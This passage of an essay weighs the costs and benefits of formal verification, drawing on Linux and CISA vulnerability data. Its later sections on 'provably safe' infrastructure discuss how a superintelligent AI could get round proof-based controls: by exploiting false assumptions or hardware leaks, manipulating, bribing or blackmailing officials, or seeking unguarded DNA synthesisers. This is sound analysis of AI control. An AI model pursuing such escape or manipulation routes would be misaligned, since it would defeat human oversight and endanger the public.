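Only losses from the excluded class belong in *B*. The patching costs include the time maintainers spend reading reports, and this can be considerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* says that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic's project. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

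Consider a library that people will use for ten years. These figures are invented, but the result doesn't depend on their exact size.

- The first proof costs $50,000, and an average repair costs 2% of that, or $1,000. The seL4 team's repairs ranged from less than 0.4% of the original effort to 17%.
- Without the proof, there is a 1% chance each year of an attack through an excluded bug that costs users $2 million. That is an expected loss of $20,000 a year.
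- The maintainers receive 20 reports a year about such bugs and spend four hours on each, at $100 an hour. That is another $8,000, so the proof avoids costs of $28,000 a year.

If the library is stable and changes four times a year, the repairs cost $4,000 a year. The proof saves a net $24,000 a year and pays for itself in just over two years.

If the library changes every week, the repairs cost $52,000 a year. The proof would then never pay for itself, even if the first proof were free. To break even over the ten years, repairs would have to average about $440 or less.

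Most weekly changes are small, so the average may be misleading. Suppose each small change costs $200 to repair, or 0.4% of the first proof's cost, and each large one costs $8,500, or 17%. With 51 small changes and one large one a year, the yearly total is $23,700, including a tenth of the first proof's cost, which is less than the $28,000 the proof avoids. With two large changes, the total is $32,000, more than the proof avoids.

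Headlines about cheap first proofs therefore leave out the most important cost for software in active development, which is repairing the proof as the code changes. If AI made repairs ten times cheaper too, the weekly library's repairs would cost $5,200 a year and the proof would easily be worth having. There is some reason to expect this, since Claude has already repaired programs and proven the new versions, and Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to reduce costs further. But Claude did only a single round of repairs, while keeping a proof up to date means handling hundreds of changes, some of which also alter what the program is supposed to do.

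The calculation also depends on who pays. In the example, the maintainers of the stable library would save only $8,000 a year in their own time, while the proof would cost $9,000 a year over the decade. The other $20,000 in savings would go to users. Unpaid volunteers would have no financial reason to commission the proof, even though it would be well worth the cost to maintainers and users combined.

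Companies that depend on the library could share the cost of the proof, just as Breunig expects them to share the cost of searching it for bugs. Expected losses grow with the number of users, while the cost of the proof stays the same, so a decompressor or parser that seldom changes and is used by thousands of companies is a very good candidate. A company's own web application is a poor candidate because it has only one owner and changes every week. Its developers might do better to prove only the few parts that rarely change, such as the code that checks passwords, and keep testing the rest.

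## Linux kernel vulnerabilities: how many would proofs have excluded?

One way to estimate how much harm a proof would prevent is to judge which known flaws it would have excluded. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) did this for the Linux kernel.

### 115 critical flaws and an imaginary operating system

"The Jury Is In: Monolithic OS Design Is Flawed" assesses what each of the 115 Linux vulnerabilities that had a severity score of at least 9 out of 10 by late 2017 would do on a hypothetical operating system. This system does everything Linux does but runs on seL4, and its file systems, network code and drivers run outside the kernel as separate programs with only the rights they need.

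The three researchers considered the damage each flaw could do to a single application, which they assumed to be free of bugs. The application uses the network, stored files and the screen, but trusts them as little as possible, for example by encrypting what it stores. If a flaw might let an attacker run code, the researchers assumed it would. Two of them scored each flaw independently, and the third decided when the scores differed. They had too little information to classify three flaws, which left 112.

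| Effect on the application in the imaginary system | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, because of the design | 33 | 29% |
| None, because of seL4's proof | 12 | 11% |
| It loses a service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker can read or alter some of its data | 43 | 38% |
| As bad as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

Design and proof together would prevent 40% of the flaws. Including those that would only deprive the application of a service, 57% would disappear or fall to low severity. Only five flaws, or 4%, would still be critical.

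One flaw that the design prevents was in a driver for wireless devices. A subtraction could give a negative length, which made the driver copy far too much network data into a buffer. On Linux, this might let an attacker control the whole machine. In the imaginary system, the attacker would control only a driver that can communicate with the Wi-Fi software and do little else.

Isolation can't help when the flaw is in a task every kernel has to do. On some Nexus phones, Linux mishandled memory pages that programs may execute but not read, which let an app gain kernel privileges. seL4 also has to manage memory pages, but its proof excludes such an error.

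A flaw in a touchscreen driver defeats both defences. The driver needs a connection that also reaches the phone's start-up software, so an attacker could replace that software and take control before the kernel starts.

### Isolation does most of the work

Without seL4's proof, the 12 flaws in the table's second row would still be critical. The other 95 prevented or weakened flaws, 85% of the total, would no longer be critical even on an unproven kernel. The proof raises this share to 96%.

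That figure may overstate the gain. A kernel of 9,000 lines might not have had those 12 flaws even without a proof. In addition, the multicore versions of seL4, which a modern phone or server would need, have no proof.

The estimated gain may also be too low, because all isolation depends on the kernel. Heiser's 2026 article on seL4 points out that three commercial systems built on small kernels, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have had critical vulnerabilities. The proof may therefore be most valuable for making isolation dependable, a benefit that a count of Linux flaws can't measure.

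Isolation also makes the proof feasible by reducing the amount of code to verify. In *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post about the study on the microkerneldude blog, Heiser says proof effort grows with the square of the program's size. Extrapolating from seL4 at that rate gives about 100 million person-years for the 26 million lines Linux had at the time, compared with tens of thousands if effort grew in proportion to size.

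### Weaknesses of the study

Heiser is one of seL4's creators, and the scores are his team's own judgements. The paper doesn't report how often the first two judges disagreed. It also scores one file system flaw inconsistently. In the text, the flaw causes only a loss of service, because the application encrypts its files, but the results table also counts a loss of confidentiality and integrity. Reclassifying one flaw hardly changes the totals, but the example shows how much the scores depend on the application being carefully designed. Biggs and colleagues concede that most existing applications are not designed this way.

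They give a margin of error of about nine percentage points. This matches the usual 95% margin for a share of 40% among 112 independent flaws:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 112) ≈ 0.09.

The true margin of error is larger because the 115 flaws are not independent. Seventy-four have identifiers from 2016 or 2017, and twelve with nearly consecutive identifiers all received the same score, which suggests that those twelve came from similar code.

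The most serious weakness is that nobody has built the alternative system. The nearest thing is LionsOS, which Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, describes as a simple system on seL4 for embedded devices. The obstacle to a larger one is that somebody would have to rewrite or adapt Linux's drivers, file systems and network code, and the new code would have flaws that we can't count by studying old ones. Speed is probably not an obstacle. Heiser starts from a busy Linux server that makes 61,000 requests to its kernel each second. If each request needed two extra round trips between programs, at 1,000 processor cycles each, the trips would use 122 million cycles a second, or 4% of a 3-gigahertz core.

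### Making the same estimate for other software

Anyone can apply this method to other software by choosing a sample of flaws, sorting them by cause, and asking what kind of proof would have excluded each one. The sample can include all reported flaws, many of which attackers never use, or only those known to have been exploited, which omits undetected attacks.

| Cause | Proof that would exclude it |
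|---|---|
| Memory error | Memory safety |
| Logic error | Functional correctness, if the specification contains the broken rule |
| Specification error | None, until someone corrects the specification |
| Configuration | A proof that this installation's settings enforce its owner's policy |
| Side channel | Noninterference, on hardware that keeps its side of a contract |
| Resource exhaustion | Limits on time and memory |

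Some cases are hard to sort. In November 2026 attackers were exploiting Cisco's Expressway, a gateway for video calls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*, Expressway did not validate certificates from other machines in its cluster even when the setting for this was on. This is a logic error, because the owner could have configured everything properly and still been exposed, but it looks like a configuration problem.

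The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. It added 15 flaws between 23 and 25 November 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions for the year up to 27 November, so these 15 are about one in twenty. The causes given below for these 15 come mainly from Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026) and Security NEXT's *悪用確認済みの脆弱性10件を「KEV」に追加* (2026).

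- Three flaws let outside input run as commands or code. Two were in Mitel's conferencing software MiCollab and one in Idunno AntiCsrf, a library meant to protect websites.
- Four let attackers reach or place files, or reach internal systems, that should have been off limits. These were in MiCollab, a medical imaging tool, an email filter and a Danfoss refrigeration controller.
- Two let attackers get past a login, in MiCollab and in Xen Orchestra, which manages virtual servers.
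- Two disclosed information, in MiCollab and the Danfoss controller.
- For four, in products from Juniper, Danfoss, Drupal and Optimizely, the published summaries describe the effect but not the cause.

None of the 11 flaws with a known cause is a memory error, so proving memory safety would have excluded none of them. Chlipala's argument implies that even a modest specification would have excluded the first three. To exclude the next six, a specification would need particular rules, such as which folder a request may read from or who counts as logged in. An attacker could make the Danfoss controller produce a report of internal addresses, user names and shop names. If its designers intended anyone to be able to request that report, the program met its specification and a proof would have succeeded.

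The Idunno AntiCsrf library has had no update for many years but still runs inside old websites, according to Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026). No maintainer remains to commission a proof or install a repaired version.

This sample is very small. Five of the 15 flaws came from a single product, and counting those five as one leaves 11 independent flaws. Even if a fifth of all exploited flaws were memory errors, a sample of 11 would include none about 9% of the time.

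### How common are memory errors?

Larger samples give very different answers, depending on the software.

| Sample | Share of memory errors |
|---|---|
| Android vulnerabilities, 2025 | Under 20% |
| 28 serious Chrome flaws, June 2026 | 61% |
| 90 flaws exploited before a patch existed, 2025 | About 35% |

The Android figure comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Google (2024) had reported 76% for 2019 and 24% for 2024. The Chrome figure is a count from SecurityWeek's list of the critical and high-severity flaws that one update fixed. Of those, 17 were memory errors.

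The 35% figure comes from *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google threat researchers Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026). They found memory errors mostly in browsers and operating system kernels, while attacks on business products often used injected commands or faulty access checks. CISA's additions in that November week were mostly vulnerabilities in business products, which may explain why none was clearly a memory error.

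These shares don't measure how much harm the flaws cause. Google notes that memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws, so a proof of memory safety may prevent more harm than the share of flaws it excludes would suggest.

### Breaches that don't begin with a software flaw

Many attackers get in without exploiting a software flaw. The telecoms company Verizon (2026) found that 31% of the data breaches in its annual report began with an exploited vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives the previous year's figure as 20%. The breaches in the 2026 report took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before the latest AI models were released.

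Stolen passwords were the first step in 13% of breaches. The remaining 56% began in other ways, including deception such as fake emails. Passwork, which sells password management, points out that stolen passwords appear at some stage in 39% of breaches.

If 31% of breaches begin with a flaw, and 35% of those flaws are memory errors, perfect memory safety everywhere would have blocked the first step in about 11% of breaches (0.31 × 0.35). This estimate is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because it treats a share of flaws as a share of breaches, and one flaw can cause thousands of breaches. Proofs that excluded every exploitable flaw would have blocked the first step in 31% of breaches.

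A proof can also hold while the system around it fails. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes how thieves took $292 million from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO after compromising a single outside verifier, which then signed a forged message. Formally verified signature-checking code would also have accepted the message. Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, argues that writing a specification forces developers to name everyone the system trusts. Doing so might have led KelpDAO to require a second verifier, but KelpDAO would still have had to make that decision itself.

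### Why past shares can mislead in both directions

The share of past attacks that proofs would have prevented overstates future protection if attackers switch to other flaws. Suppose memory errors account for 35% of attacks and proofs exclude all such errors. Attacks fall by 35% only if every attacker who relied on memory errors gives up. If half of those attackers find another way in, attacks fall by 17.5%.

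The figures for 2025 are consistent with such switching. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think browser defences are working, although attackers may also have become better at hiding. But the total number of these flaws rose from 78 in 2024 to 90 in 2025, and a record 48% were in business products. Attackers who broke out of a browser's sandbox in 2025 went through the operating system or device-specific software rather than the sandbox's own general code.

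The share of past flaws that proofs would have excluded can also understate protection, because isolation limits the damage from the flaws that remain. Of the 67 Linux flaws that neither the design nor the proof would have prevented, the hypothetical system would have confined the effects of 62 to part of the machine.

Attackers also need several flaws at once to compromise a well-defended device. Charrier and colleagues found phone attacks that chained three or more flaws. If each flaw in a chain of three has an independent 35% chance of being a memory error, about 73% of such chains (1 − 0.65³) contain at least one. Excluding memory errors would break those chains until attackers found other flaws to use instead.

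### What memory-safe languages achieve more cheaply

Rust provides part of this benefit without a separate proof. Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, and caught it before release. Google's older C and C++ code has had about 1,000 per million. A single case is weak evidence for an exact rate, but even a rate five times higher would be only a thousandth of the older code's. The comparison probably favours Rust somewhat, since people have had less time to search the newer code.

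Rust also seems to save developers time. Vander Stoep reports that Android's Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. By contrast, Heiser estimated that building and proving seL4 cost two to three times as much as developing a similar system with ordinary quality checks. For new code, a memory-safe language is a better first step than formal verification.

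Developers can then concentrate proofs on what the language doesn't cover. About 4% of Android's Rust is in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers can bypass some of the checks, and the one near-miss was in unsafe code. Proving those blocks correct would take far less work than proving all five million lines.

Two memory errors in the Linux function that reads descriptions of video formats from USB cameras show how the methods differ. Biggs and colleagues judged that isolation alone would have made the first, a buffer overflow from 2008, harmless to their application. Attackers later used the second to unlock phones. In that error, the function counted the items in a description, reserved memory for that many, and could then write more than it had counted.

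*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes rewriting this code in Rust. When Klaus's team put the later flaw back into both versions, the C version wrote past its buffer, which could have allowed a takeover, while the Rust version halted safely. The team then proved in Lean that the correct version never counts too few items, which rules out a halt from this cause. By August they had not finished proving that valid input never causes a halt for any reason.

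The same code has another bug that neither the language nor that proof excluded. Both versions calculate a picture's size by multiplying its width, height and bits per pixel in 32-bit arithmetic. As in the adding service, a large result can wrap round, so the driver may record a size that is far too small, or even zero. The wrong size doesn't cause a memory error, because the copying code checks how much memory it really has. A proof would exclude this bug only if its specification required the right size.

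Changing languages also doesn't protect code that nobody rewrites. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that Google's November update fixed a critical buffer overflow in C++ code for making preview images, in a file with a 2017 copyright date. Google says an attacker could exploit it without the user doing anything. Developers can either rewrite such code or prove the existing version safe, as Anthropic and Theorem did for parts of the 123 libraries. A proof avoids the risk that a rewrite behaves differently from the original, but developers have to maintain it.

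## Provably safe infrastructure against a superintelligent attacker

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, extend the argument for proofs from software to the physical world. They propose using proofs to protect laboratories, weapons and computer chips from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They argue that no other approach can guarantee that people stay in control of such an AI.

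### Why a superintelligence can't do the impossible

Tegmark and Omohundro start from the fact that no AI, however capable, can prove a false statement or do something that is provably impossible. People can also check an AI's proofs easily. The checker for one proof system, Metamath, is 300 lines of Python.

An AI's calculations harm people only when they lead to harmful actions, and many such actions need machines. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want each dangerous machine to contain secure hardware that checks a formal rule before the machine acts, an arrangement they call a provable contract. A drone might need a valid digital signature before it takes off, and a processor might run only programs that come with a proof of safety. Other contracts, called meta-contracts, would set out how people may change the rules, for instance by a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear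 weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" uses Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. The paper infers that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

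The lack of a safety proof shows that an attack exists only if the axioms describe the computer completely, and descriptions of physical systems always leave something out. Suppose the axioms omit the fact that 64-bit addition is exact when the result fits in 64 bits. Nobody could then prove the repaired adding service correct, because the axioms would also allow a machine that adds wrongly, but the real service would still return correct sums.

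### A DNA synthesiser that needs a signature

One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. Their 2023 paper calls for synthesisers that won't operate without a proof of safety, so that terrorists can't use one to make a virus that an AI has designed. In 2024 Omohundro described a simpler version, in which the machine makes only sequences that an official body has approved and digitally signed. Its specification could be:

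for every sequence *s*: if the machine makes *s*, it has received the official body's valid signature on *s*.

This rule doesn't mention viruses or human bodies, which makes it much easier to prove. But a real machine prevents harm only if all of the following are true.

1. The official body signs only safe sequences. People make this judgement, perhaps with the help of a database, and the proof doesn't cover it.
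2. Nobody else can produce a valid signature. The signing key has to stay secret, and forging a signature has to be too much work for any attacker, which nobody has proven.
3. The control program checks the signature before it starts the synthesiser. Engineers could prove this much as others proved seL4, if the processor behaves as their model predicts.
4. Nothing except the control program can start the synthesiser.
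5. Sensors detect any attempt to open or alter the machine, which then erases the cryptographic keys it needs to operate.
6. The machine in the laboratory matches the design in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges it until it opens a back door.

An attacker needs only one of the six conditions to be false. Someone who is 95% sure of each condition, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 74% sure that all six are true (0.95⁶).

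Current software verification methods mainly address the third condition. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection and reliable sensors among the unsolved problems. A machine might measure temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, and compare several sensors in case an attacker has altered one. For a full guarantee, they would like a proof that the machine detects every physically possible attack. They acknowledge that erasing the keys creates a new weakness, because an attacker could deliberately trigger the sensors to disable the machine.

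### Proofs about bodies, bridges and aircraft

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in the landing computer's design, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

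He thinks the biological version of the DNA proof is hopeless for now. To prove a new virus harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes. Simulating one person for one year would therefore take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were as simple as that one.

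The researchers would also need to know the body's initial state. In 2024 Google scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes. AI may soon write proofs very well, but Dickson sees little sign that it will supply such models and measurements in time.

Dickson's last objection applies to the signature version too. Anyone can check a mathematical proof on their own computer, but the buyer of a synthesiser also has to check that the proof describes the machine they have. Users of an online chatbot have no way to check this. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continual physical inspections, which would create their own security risks.

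In the discussion that followed, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points. But he said that he and Tegmark weren't proposing to predict what arbitrary DNA does to the human body, only that the synthesiser should enforce an official body's decision about which sequences are safe. This reply deals with the biological objection by relying on that official body's judgement, which no proof supports.

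He also pointed out that people can prove things about a physical system without simulating it. Take a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with no friction. If *x* is its distance from the resting point and *v* its speed, then its energy

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

never changes. Since ½*mv*² can't be negative, ½*kx*² is at most *E*, and the weight can never be further than √(2*E*/*k*) from the resting point. This limit holds forever, and an engineer who knows only the maximum energy can still calculate it. Exact initial conditions are therefore sometimes unnecessary. But the limit fails if someone pushes the weight, because a push adds energy. A proof against an attacker would also have to limit how hard the attacker can push. Another participant doubted that anyone would find such neat shortcuts for complex AI systems.

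Omohundro's other example was bridges, which engineers make safe by following design rules. Lean could check whether a design follows those rules. A critic replied that the rules assume an honest designer, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could design one that does while following every rule. Omohundro accepted that present engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful attackers. He wants proofs that cover every action such an attacker could take, but for most physical systems nobody has listed those actions.

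Some proofs about physical systems exist. In 2015, researchers verified part of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Their proof assumes that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. This assumption is reasonable for guarding against ordinary accidents, but a saboteur could make it false.

Other participants pointed out that related proposals ask only for a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Dickson answered that, for the most serious threats, the limit would have to be very close to zero to be useful. If a synthesiser wrongly accepted 1% of dangerous requests, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who could work out which requests it accepts would need only one attempt.

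To match machines to proofs, Omohundro proposes keeping trustworthy records of each component's manufacture and maintenance. Such records would make parts harder to substitute, but they depend on the sensors and people that produce them. Dickson's objection therefore still stands against the signature version, though his biological objections mostly don't.

### Proofs about the AI itself

Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about AI systems, for example that one never lies or never helps make a biological weapon. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he thinks such proofs are far beyond present methods. He likes formal verification for ordinary software, and he maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million developers use.

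Even a small language model contains a few billion numbers, called weights, and verification tools can't usefully handle that many. Researchers could simplify the task by treating the weights as exact, but the computer rounds them, so the theorem would be about a different system. It would be like proving the 32-bit adding service correct using unlimited integers.

Hatfield-Dodds also criticises plans to prove an AI safe relative to a mathematical model of the world, because someone would still have to show that the model is accurate enough. He would therefore rather researchers studied the threats directly. He says the DNA proof would need something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

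Tegmark and Omohundro hope that researchers, with help from AI, will extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify than billions of weights. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by Tegmark, describes a small success in which an automated system analyzed a network that had learned to add, then wrote Python code to do the same job. The researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the network's training data.

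Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition can be specified in one line, but nobody has a similar specification for giving good medical advice. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code will match machine learning at the tasks it does best. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can turn its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

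Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification in what he calls a portfolio of safety methods. Some of its advocates take a similar view and compare it to a slice of Swiss cheese, because each layer of defence has holes and an attack succeeds only where the holes line up. They want to prove that the software around an AI is correct, not that the AI has good values. An AI trying to escape would then have to look for a hardware leak or a mistake in the specification. Omohundro accepts that, for some time, engineers will have to combine proven parts in unproven ways, but he regards everything unproven as a potential vulnerability.

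### A small proven core

Buterin's 2026 design requires much less proof. A small verified core controls whatever matters most, such as money and personal data. All other programs run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need, so the core still protects the user if one of them fails. Because the user may lose everything if the core fails, Buterin wants developers to keep it small and to use the productivity they gain from AI to make it safer. He suggests Ethereum, operating system kernels, some hardware and the systems behind internet-connected devices as cores.

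Suppose a phone's core holds the owner's payment key and signs a payment only after the owner confirms the amount and recipient on a screen that other programs can't alter. An attacker who takes over a shopping app can show false prices but can't send money without the owner's confirmation, so nobody has to prove anything about the app or the shop's honesty.

| Design | What people have to prove | What they have to trust |
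|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesiser, biological version | Nothing it makes can harm people | Models of viruses and human bodies, as well as the machine |
| DNA synthesiser, signature version | It makes only signed sequences, even if someone tampers with it | The official body, the signature scheme, the sensors and the factory |
| Buterin's core | The core meets its specification, and other programs can't exceed their permissions | The hardware, the permissions and the user's decisions |

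seL4's integrity theorem already establishes the kind of confinement that Buterin's core needs. His design is therefore far closer to existing technology than either synthesiser. It also addresses an easier problem. The phone's core protects its owner from other people's programs, and the owner has no reason to break it open. The synthesiser has to protect the public from its owner, who may be the attacker and can work on the machine in private for months.

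### Where intelligence still helps an attacker

Advocates of proof are right that some barriers don't depend on how clever the attacker is. Suppose the synthesiser also requires a random, single-use 128-bit code known only to it and the official body. An attacker who tried a billion codes a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of guessing it. A superintelligence guessing at the same speed would have the same odds, because a random code has no pattern to discover. It also couldn't make a component violate a true theorem whose assumptions hold.

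A more intelligent attacker would be better at finding a false assumption, such as that the code is truly random or that the chip doesn't leak it through its power use. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro thinks the known laws of physics are complete enough for everyday conditions. He is probably right that new physics isn't the main danger here, since an attacker is much more likely to find a badly placed sensor.

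The attacker could also persuade someone to approve the sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, so they don't want small groups to control dangerous machines. But people would still write the contracts, vote on changes and decide which sequences are safe. Requiring several signatures would help. If an AI had an independent 20% chance of persuading each of five officials, it would persuade all five about once in 3,000 attempts. But the chances wouldn't be independent if all five relied on the same false safety report.

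Finally, the attacker could choose another target. Even if 99 in every 100 DNA synthesisers required a signature, an attacker would look for one that didn't. Omohundro noted that in 2024 anyone could buy a synthesiser without such controls for a few thousand dollars.

How much proofs help before most systems have them depends on the harm. A thief who wants one particular bank's money has to get past that bank's defences, so a proof protects the bank even if no other bank has one. Someone who wants to make a virus can use any suitable machine, so proofs give the public little protection until nearly every machine has them.

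For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard that all makers of powerful hardware would have to follow. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests banning the most general AI systems unless their makers can give quantitative limits on the danger, as drug companies must. Omohundro's final design would require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger before it is complete. Even with the proofs, governments would still have to agree on such rules and enforce them.

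### What people had built and funded by late 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro were right about how quickly AI would learn to write proofs. In 2023 they admitted that AI wasn't yet good enough at this for their plan, but hoped it soon would be. Three years later, AI agents had formally verified the core of Signal's protocol down to its machine instructions.

Progress on the physical side is harder to find. Apple and Intel already sell chips with protected areas for secret keys, and Omohundro says the synthesiser would need something similar, plus proven tamper detection. No such synthesiser appears to exist.

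Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has supported the wider idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. ARIA gave the programme £59 million, well below what Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think sound foundations would cost for low-level software alone.

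The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA therefore cancelled the programme's Technical Area 2 and decided to develop a broader set of mathematical tools instead of paying for specialised AI systems to use them.

By June 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described the programme's focus as better tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity. Dalrymple had become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann had taken over as director. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. The new focus moves the programme towards software, where proofs have worked best so far. ARIA says it still believes in the programme's vision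 and attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that proofs about physical systems are impossible.
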